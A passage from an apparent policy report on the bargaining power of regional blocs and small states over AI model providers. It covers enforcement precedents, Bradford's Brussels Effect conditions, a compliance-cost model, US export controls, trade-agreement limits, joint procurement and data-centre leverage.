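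The same imbalance weakens the contracts that Kashyap recommends. A large Singaporean bank can negotiate with a model provider, while a microfinance company in Laos must accept the standard terms. A regulator can help by requiring every bank it supervises to obtain the same few terms, because a provider that refuses them then risks losing the whole sector. Even so, a provider may not find a small sector worth a special contract.

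Regulating deployers also misses products that people use directly. No Malaysian company had deployed Grok, so the government had no local company to hold responsible and had to block the service. A bank testing a model for its own use would also not learn whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

Malaysia and Indonesia can use this method while they prepare their own AI rules. Malaysia's digital minister told parliament on 5 October 2026 that the government would introduce an AI Governance Bill early in 2027 to complement existing sector laws. Indonesia had two presidential regulations awaiting signature in September, one on an AI roadmap and one on AI ethics. Its financial regulator has already issued guidance on AI for banks.

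### What the smallest states lack

Orders that stopped a product or a use of data at once brought results faster than fines.

| Order | Time to an agreement or lifting | What the government obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria's $220 million fine, July 2024 | Still negotiating after 26 months | A tribunal ruling in its favour |
| Nigeria's data protection orders, February 2025 | 8 months | General promises and its legal fees |
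| Brazil's suspension, July 2024 | 59 days | Notices, an easier opt-out and no training on minors' data |
| Indonesia's block, January 2026 | 22 days | A written commitment from X |
| Malaysia's block, January 2026 | Nearly two weeks | New safety measures, with few public details |

The cases differ in other ways, and the images from Grok were so plainly harmful that xAI would have found them hard to defend. But delay helped Meta in Nigeria, where it could keep its money and continue its practices while the case was argued, and hurt the companies in the other three countries. A poor state that cannot afford years of litigation should probably prefer an order to stop.

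A national order works only if the company cares about that country's market. Nigeria has 154 million internet users, according to ABC News' *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million*, and Brazil has more than 200 million people. Malaysia, the smallest of the five countries, has about 35 million people and is much richer than most members of the African blocs. If Togo alone had blocked Grok, xAI might not have noticed.

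These countries also had a regulator with a suitable law before the dispute began. Brazil's data protection act and the competition act that Nigeria used against WhatsApp both date from 2018, and Malaysia's communications regulator is more than 25 years old. By contrast, four ECOWAS members still had no data protection law in early 2024. A law passed after a scandal may come too late to stop the harm.

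Courts made a difference mainly in Nigeria. The tribunal's decision turned a regulator's opinion into a debt that Meta could not simply dismiss, and the Lagos judge gave users a way to seek a remedy after a regulator had settled. To use courts this way, a country needs judges who can follow a dispute about data processing and regulators who can pay lawyers to oppose Meta's. In a very small administration, one such case could occupy the whole legal staff.

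A small low-income state may well have had a similar success, since this comparison is not based on a dedicated search for one. The closest cases involve larger countries. Uganda, which has about 50 million people, ruled against Google in 2025, but the order mainly required the company to register. Nepal, which has about 30 million, blocked TikTok in November 2023 and restored it nine months later, after the company agreed to cooperate with the authorities.

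Nepal tried again in September 2025, blocking 26 platforms, including Facebook and YouTube, because they had not registered with the government. Young people, who were also angry about corruption, protested, and security forces killed at least 19 of them on the first day. The government lifted the block that night, and the prime minister resigned the next day. A small state that blocks a popular service may therefore suffer more than the company does, especially if its citizens suspect it of wanting to silence them.

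A safer course is to build on another country's success. A Paraguayan regulator could read the Brazilian decision, check whether Paraguayans have the same opt-out and, if not, ask Meta to offer it, although Meta would not have to agree.

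## Market size and the bargaining position with model providers

Whether Meta would grant a Paraguayan request depends mainly on what it would lose by refusing. A bloc can raise that loss by combining its members' markets, but the smallest members gain the most from this, and the largest, whose consent the others need, gain much less. All five blocs are also exposed to the United States, which can cut off models and chips and put tariffs on their exports.

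### Bradford's conditions

The EU often changes how companies behave outside Europe without asking other governments to agree. Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012) named this influence. Companies may apply European rules worldwide because selling one product is easier than selling several, or foreign governments may copy the rules into their own laws.

Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gave five conditions that must all hold before a government can regulate companies worldwide in this way. Its market must be too large for companies to abandon. It needs regulators who can apply its rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. It must regulate something that cannot move away, such as consumers, rather than capital, which can. Companies must also prefer to sell one version of the product everywhere, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

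The table gives rounded 2024 estimates of size and regulatory capacity. The EU's output that year was about $19 trillion, or $43,000 per person.

| Bloc | Output compared with the EU's | Output per person | Regional body with direct power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOWAS | 3% | $1,300 | Competition authority |
| EAC | 2% | $1,000 | Competition authority |
| ASEAN | 21% | $5,800 | None |
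| Mercosur | 15% | $10,700 | None |
| GCC | 12% | $38,000 | None |

The five blocs together have nearly four times the EU's population but only about half its economic output. The two blocs whose regional authorities can fine companies have by far the smallest markets.

Bradford links regulatory capacity to output per person rather than total output, partly because richer consumers care more about strict protection. Only the Gulf states come close to Europe on that measure, and they have shown little interest in regulating AI together. Vietnam's AI law suggests that poorer governments sometimes want strict rules too. But none of the five blocs imposes binding duties on model providers, so none currently meets Bradford's condition on strict rules.

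Every bloc meets the condition on customers, since people will not emigrate to avoid a rule on chatbots. Non-divisibility is less clear. A provider trains a large model once, at great expense, and sells it in many countries, so a rule that changed the training would probably affect users worldwide. But the provider can vary notices, filters and opt-outs by country much more cheaply, because it runs the service on its own servers and can usually tell where a user is. Meta did this with its notices about AI training in Europe and Brazil.

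A bloc that demands safer answers in Kiswahili should expect companies to make changes only for its own users, which may be all it wants. It would need a market closer in size to Europe's to change how a company trains or releases a model.

The 2022 report *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* predicted that companies and governments abroad would follow parts of the EU's AI rules. Vietnam's law and Brazil's bill already borrow from the AI Act. It is too early to judge whether companies will do the same, because the European Commission has had its powers over general-purpose models only since August 2026.

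Bradford argues that European rules are easier for countries with less skilled administrations to copy because the rules are precise and drafted in several languages. The EU publishes its laws in English, French and Portuguese, the official languages of ECOWAS, so a ministry in Bissau can start from the official Portuguese text.

### When a provider complies

Suppose an authority orders a provider to run safety tests and report serious failures. A simple rule predicts that the provider will comply if:

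(chance of a fine × size of the fine) + (chance of losing the market × yearly profit there) > yearly cost of complying

The yearly profit must also exceed the yearly cost of complying, or the provider would do better to leave. This limits what penalties can achieve. If a provider makes a profit of $200,000 a year in a country, no fine will make it accept duties that cost $700,000 a year.

The example below uses invented numbers for a bloc of 12 members. Complying costs the provider $600,000 a year for tests, documents and a legal representative, plus $100,000 per country for language work and reporting. If a government blocks the product, the provider loses a year's profit in that country.

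| | One small state | Whole bloc | Only the largest member enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit where the rule is enforced | $0.2 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| Fine | $0.1 million | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Chance of a fine, and of a block | 10% each | 40% each | 40% each |
| Expected loss from ignoring the rule | $0.03 million | $4.4 million | $2.2 million |
| Cost of complying there | $0.7 million | $1.8 million | $0.7 million |
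| Provider's best choice | Ignore the rule | Comply in all 12 countries | Comply in the largest member only |

The small state could not give the provider a financial reason to comply even if punishment were certain, because the fine and the lost profit add up to only $0.3 million, while complying costs $1.8 million. The whole bloc could do so with a chance of punishment of about one in six. However, governments carry out only about a fifth of the ECOWAS Court's judgments. If they enforced a regional order against an AI provider equally rarely, the provider's expected loss would be $2.2 million, not much more than the cost of complying.

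When only the largest member enforces, the other 11 gain little protection. Extending the safeguards to them would cost the provider $1.1 million a year. Even if each had a 10% chance of punishing the provider, its expected loss across the 11 would total only $0.55 million. The provider would treat all 12 alike only if running a separate version for the other 11 cost more than the remaining $0.55 million a year.

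The small state can improve its position by making compliance cheaper. If it accepted documents that the provider had already prepared for Brussels or a larger neighbour, the cost might fall from $700,000 to, say, $50,000. A one in six chance of punishment would then be enough to make the provider comply, whereas at $700,000 even certain punishment would not.

The rule leaves out precedent. Meta fought a Nigerian fine that it could easily have paid, probably in part because other regulators were watching. It also leaves out growth, since a provider may accept losses in a country it expects to become richer.

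Chatbot providers may currently make very little profit, because they pay for the computing power behind every answer. A country with many free users and few subscribers may bring in no profit, so a provider can threaten to leave it more credibly than a social network can. However, OpenAI does want paying customers in Southeast Asia. It launched a subscription costing about $4.50 a month in Indonesia in September 2025 and extended it to most other ASEAN members within weeks.

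### Who gains from acting together

How much a member gains from acting with the rest of its bloc depends on its size. The table compares each bloc with its largest and smallest members, again using rounded estimates for 2024. The country with the smallest economy is often not the one with the fewest people.

| Bloc | Output against largest member | Output against smallest member | Population against largest member | Population against smallest member |
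|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOWAS | 2.1 times Nigeria's | 240 times Guinea-Bissau's | 1.6 times Nigeria's | 720 times Cabo Verde's |
| EAC | 2.9 times Kenya's | 160 times Burundi's | 3.2 times DR Congo's | 29 times South Sudan's |
| ASEAN | 2.9 times Indonesia's | 2,100 times Timor-Leste's | 2.4 times Indonesia's | 1,500 times Brunei's |
| Mercosur | 1.4 times Brazil's | 70 times Paraguay's | 1.3 times Brazil's | 80 times Uruguay's |
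| GCC | 1.9 times Saudi Arabia's | 50 times Bahrain's | 1.7 times Saudi Arabia's | 38 times Bahrain's |

The figures for the smallest economies are rough, and Burundi's varies a lot with the exchange rate used.

Brazil would gain least from regulating regionally. A common Mercosur rule would add about 40% to the market it already controls, but Brazil would have to accept terms that Argentina could agree to. Kenya and Indonesia have better reasons to act regionally, because their blocs' markets are almost three times the size of their own. Nigeria is somewhere in between, and its regulators have already acted against Meta on their own.

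Small members gain a great deal of bargaining power from a bloc, but mainly because large members belong to it. Nigeria produces almost half of ECOWAS's output, and Brazil produces more than 70% of Mercosur's. A Mercosur rule that Brazil ignored would have little influence on a provider, even if the other four members enforced it fully.

Economic output is probably a better guide than population to what a provider could lose. Reliable figures for AI revenue by country are hard to find, but some companies have published usage data. Microsoft estimated that 64% of working-age people in the UAE and 61% in Singapore used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about 16% worldwide. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that people in Singapore used Claude about 4.6 times as much as their share of the world's working-age population would suggest. The ratio was 0.36 for Indonesia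 and 0.2 for Nigeria.

By those ratios, Nigeria's 230 million people used Claude only about a third more than Singapore's six million. Nigerians may prefer other AI products, so the gap in overall AI use per person is probably smaller. Still, a provider could lose almost as much business in Singapore as in Nigeria, which makes Singapore's support very valuable to ASEAN. Southeast Asia's market is also growing. Cepeda cites a forecast by Google, Temasek and Bain that the region's digital economy will grow from $368 billion in 2026 to more than $1 trillion by 2035.

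### Withdrawal and downloadable models

A provider can avoid a rule by keeping its product out of the market. Meta told Nigeria it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram there. It has also withheld AI products from the much richer EU, where in 2024 it declined to release a model that handles images as well as text, citing unpredictable regulation. Since Meta was willing to withhold products from the EU, a threat to do the same in Togo or Laos would be quite believable.

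Companies do not always follow through on threats to withdraw. Withdrawal gives competitors an opening, and a provider that leaves all of ASEAN gives them that opening in 11 countries. A provider therefore has more to lose by withdrawing when members act together, provided that they do not secretly offer it exemptions.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit a bloc's leverage. The developer may earn nothing from a user in Nairobi, so a fine based on regional turnover could be zero. Blocking the developer's website would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

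Someone still has to run the model, and the largest ones need expensive hardware. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, needs about 405 gigabytes of memory when compressed to one byte per weight. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has enough and costs roughly $300,000. A regulator can find the bank or hosting company that owns such a server, but it can do little about someone using a smaller model on a laptop to write fraudulent messages.

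Downloadable models also strengthen a government's position with the companies that sell access. A health ministry that can run a good enough model itself can refuse a provider's poor terms and cope if the provider withdraws. A bloc could share one such system among several ministries as a backup. The bloc would then be responsible for the safeguards, because users can remove them from an open-weight model.

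### American control of models and chips

A provider may also have to obey its own government. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on 1 July. A Lawfare analysis in October called the arrangement that has developed around such interventions a de facto licensing system.

A bloc could not have prevented those 19 days without the models by fining Anthropic, because the company did not choose to withdraw them. The same controls could stop a provider from complying with a foreign order, such as a regional testing centre's demand for an unreleased model that the American government did not want to leave the country. The bloc would then have to negotiate with that government as well as the company.

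A hospital or ministry can partly protect itself by arranging a second supplier from another country or downloading a model that covers its essential work. A group of governments could bear the cost much more easily than Sierra Leone alone.

The United States also controls chip exports. In the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), Malaysia promised to align with all unilateral American export controls in force and to keep its companies from undermining them. In return, the United States may take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it administers those controls. Argentina made a weaker commitment, to coordinate its controls with American ones "when appropriate". The Gulf states negotiate chip licences separately, so each has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington even when a neighbour wants stricter rules.

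President Trump offered in November 2026 to work with ASEAN countries on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to The Star's *Trump offers to work with Asean on superintelligence* (2026). ASEAN could use the offer to ask for specific commitments, such as advance warning before Washington cuts off access to a model, or copies of the American testing centre's results.

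### Trade agreements that limit digital rules

The United States has also used trade deals to limit other countries' digital rules. CCIA, the industry association that asked Vietnam to delay its AI law, compares ten of these deals in *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026). Four of the partners belong to the blocs examined here: Argentina, Cambodia, Indonesia and Malaysia. None belongs to ECOWAS, the East African Community or the GCC.

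All ten partners promise not to discriminate against American digital products, and nine extend the promise to digital services. An AI law that treats American, Chinese and local companies alike should be compatible with that promise. A user threshold that only American companies reached might lead to a complaint, but Malaysia would have a reasonable defence, because a footnote to its agreement affirms its right to regulate in the public interest.

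Malaysia and Argentina also promise not to impose digital services taxes, or similar taxes, that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". A fee on large AI providers, such as one attached to a notification duty, could break this promise if nearly all the companies paying it were American. Charging Chinese providers the same fee would lower the risk.

The clauses on technology may matter more for testing. Neither country can make access to a technology, source code or "other proprietary knowledge" a condition of doing business. Both can still require a company to hand over source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation. Model weights probably count as a technology, but this exception does not mention them, so the ban may still apply to them during an investigation.

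Neither Malaysia nor Argentina would break the technology clause in its agreement by sending prompts to a public chatbot. A law that required providers to submit each new model for testing before launch would be much riskier. Malaysia has more room in finance, because its agreement exempts measures that protect the soundness of financial companies, while Argentina's technology clause has no such exemption. Malaysia's central bank could probably make banks test the models they buy.

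Cambodia agreed, as none of the other nine did, not to introduce a digital competition regime that "unreasonably or unjustifiably restricts U ...". Rules like those COMESA adopted for gatekeeper platforms might be open to challenge under that wording. The agreement acknowledges in its preamble that Cambodia is a least developed country and gives it five years to modernise customs procedures, but the competition clause has no transition period. Cambodia may have given up few powers that it planned to use soon, but a common ASEAN law on AI platforms would now have to avoid conflicting with the clause or leave Cambodia out.

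These bilateral promises can also affect regional negotiations. Malaysia must consult the United States before entering a new digital trade agreement with another country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests", a phrase their agreement does not define. This requirement does not give the United States a veto, but the United States may end its agreement with Malaysia and restore higher tariffs if Malaysia signs a bilateral free trade or preferential economic agreement that has the same effect. Because ASEAN decides by consensus, pressure on Malaysia could weaken a regional text for all 11 members.

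Mercosur's Parliament saw a similar risk in Argentina's agreement. In April 2026 it asked for the full text and for an explanation of whether the agreement limits the obligations Argentina can accept in the bloc's joint negotiations (Parlamento del Mercosur, *Recomendar al CMC que requiera al Gobierno de la República Argentina*, 2026). The agreement does not contain Malaysia's duty to consult on digital trade agreements, but its promise not to discriminate would still apply to any law that Argentina passed to carry out a Mercosur rule.

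Neither agreement appears to be in force yet. Argentina had not sent its text to Congress by 31 August, although American officials had just urged it to do so (Buenos Aires Times, *Trump administration urges Milei to advance US-Argentina trade deal*, 2026). In July, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, promised to consult members of parliament before the government decided whether to ratify (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026).

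Malaysia may also receive less than it expected. The US Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's tariffs in February, and the administration has been preparing new ones to partly replace them (Free Malaysia Today, *Trump administration set to unveil new tariffs after excess industrial capacity probe*, 2026). On 1 December Johari told parliament that duties on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, although the US committed in the agreement not to exceed 19% (Free Malaysia Today, *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari*, 2026). If Washington does not keep to the limit, Malaysia has less reason to accept the digital clauses.

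The tariff threat may constrain governments more than the legal text does. About 10% of Argentina's exports go to the United States, including beef under a quota that the Trump administration raised from 20,000 to 100,000 tonnes. If Washington retaliated against an AI rule, ranchers could lose more money than any AI company. In July 2025 Trump cited Brazilian court orders against American social media companies as one reason for a 50% tariff on Brazil's goods. A bloc can spread that pressure across several governments, but each member may be tempted to make its own deal.

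### Buying AI together

Governments also buy AI tools, so ministries, schools and public hospitals can write safety conditions into their contracts. A provider that refuses the conditions loses the sale. Withholding a sale, unlike imposing a fine, does not require going to court or collecting money abroad.

Suppose eight East African governments together bought 50,000 AI subscriptions for civil servants at $240 each a year, for a total of $12 million. If the provider kept a quarter as profit, it would earn $3 million, well above the $1.4 million cost of meeting the safety duties in all eight countries under the earlier assumptions. If one government bought 5,000 subscriptions, the provider would earn $300,000, less than the $700,000 cost of complying in one country.

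The contract could include the terms that Kashyap recommends for deployers, such as incident reports and notice of updates. It could also let the governments' testers try each new version in local languages, and require the provider to help customers move their work elsewhere if the provider's home government cut off the service. Most of these safeguards would help other users too, since the provider would probably fix a dangerous answer in Kiswahili for everybody.

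Small states already buy other products jointly. The Gulf states have pooled their purchases of medicines since the late 1970s, and the Eastern Caribbean states since the 1980s. One survey found that the Eastern Caribbean states paid over a third less for common drugs than they would have paid separately.

The technology clauses in the Malaysian and Argentine agreements do not apply to government procurement. As buyers, both governments can therefore demand access that they could not require as a condition of market entry. This may be the largest opening the agreements leave for AI safety.

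Joint buying is hard to organize because ministries follow different procurement laws and budget calendars. Mercosur's protocol on government contracts took more than six years to take effect in its first two member states. A provider would also want payment in advance from governments that already owe the East African Community tens of millions of dollars. Relying on one company for thousands of offices would create a new vulnerability, so the governments would do better to choose two suppliers. A joint contract would give them no influence over a provider that did not want government business.

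### Local data and data-centre sites

Some providers want text and speech in languages that are scarce online. A national broadcaster's archive in Hausa or Kinyarwanda might help a model understand dialects it handles badly, and its owner could ask for free access, local safety tests or money in return.

Countries have the most bargaining power before they sell their recordings, because once a company has trained a model on the recordings, removing what it has learned is very hard. Countries that share a language can also undercut one another. If Kenya asked for strict conditions on its Kiswahili archives, a provider could go to Tanzania. A common East African licence would prevent this if broadcasters and universities respected it. The licence should leave out medical files and other private records, however valuable, because people gave those details for another purpose.

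Data-centre sites give some blocs more leverage. The Gulf has energy and capital, and Malaysia has attracted many large projects. But companies can choose where to build data centres, and Bradford considers such mobile targets hard to regulate. Johor competes with Thailand and Indonesia, and Riyadh competes with Abu Dhabi, so each government is tempted to offer tax breaks and light rules.

A government gains bargaining power once a data centre is built, because the company cannot easily move the building, its cooling system or its power connection. Investors know this and ask for long-term guarantees before they build. A government therefore has to settle its conditions at the start, ideally together with its neighbours.

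A bloc could ask every new data centre to reserve one per cent of its computing power for public use. At a 100-megawatt site, that is one megawatt, enough to run several hundred advanced chips, which is more than a small testing team would normally need. Because the condition would be the same across the bloc, it would give investors no reason to prefer one member over another. The United States would probably still control who could use the chips, so the agreement would need its approval.
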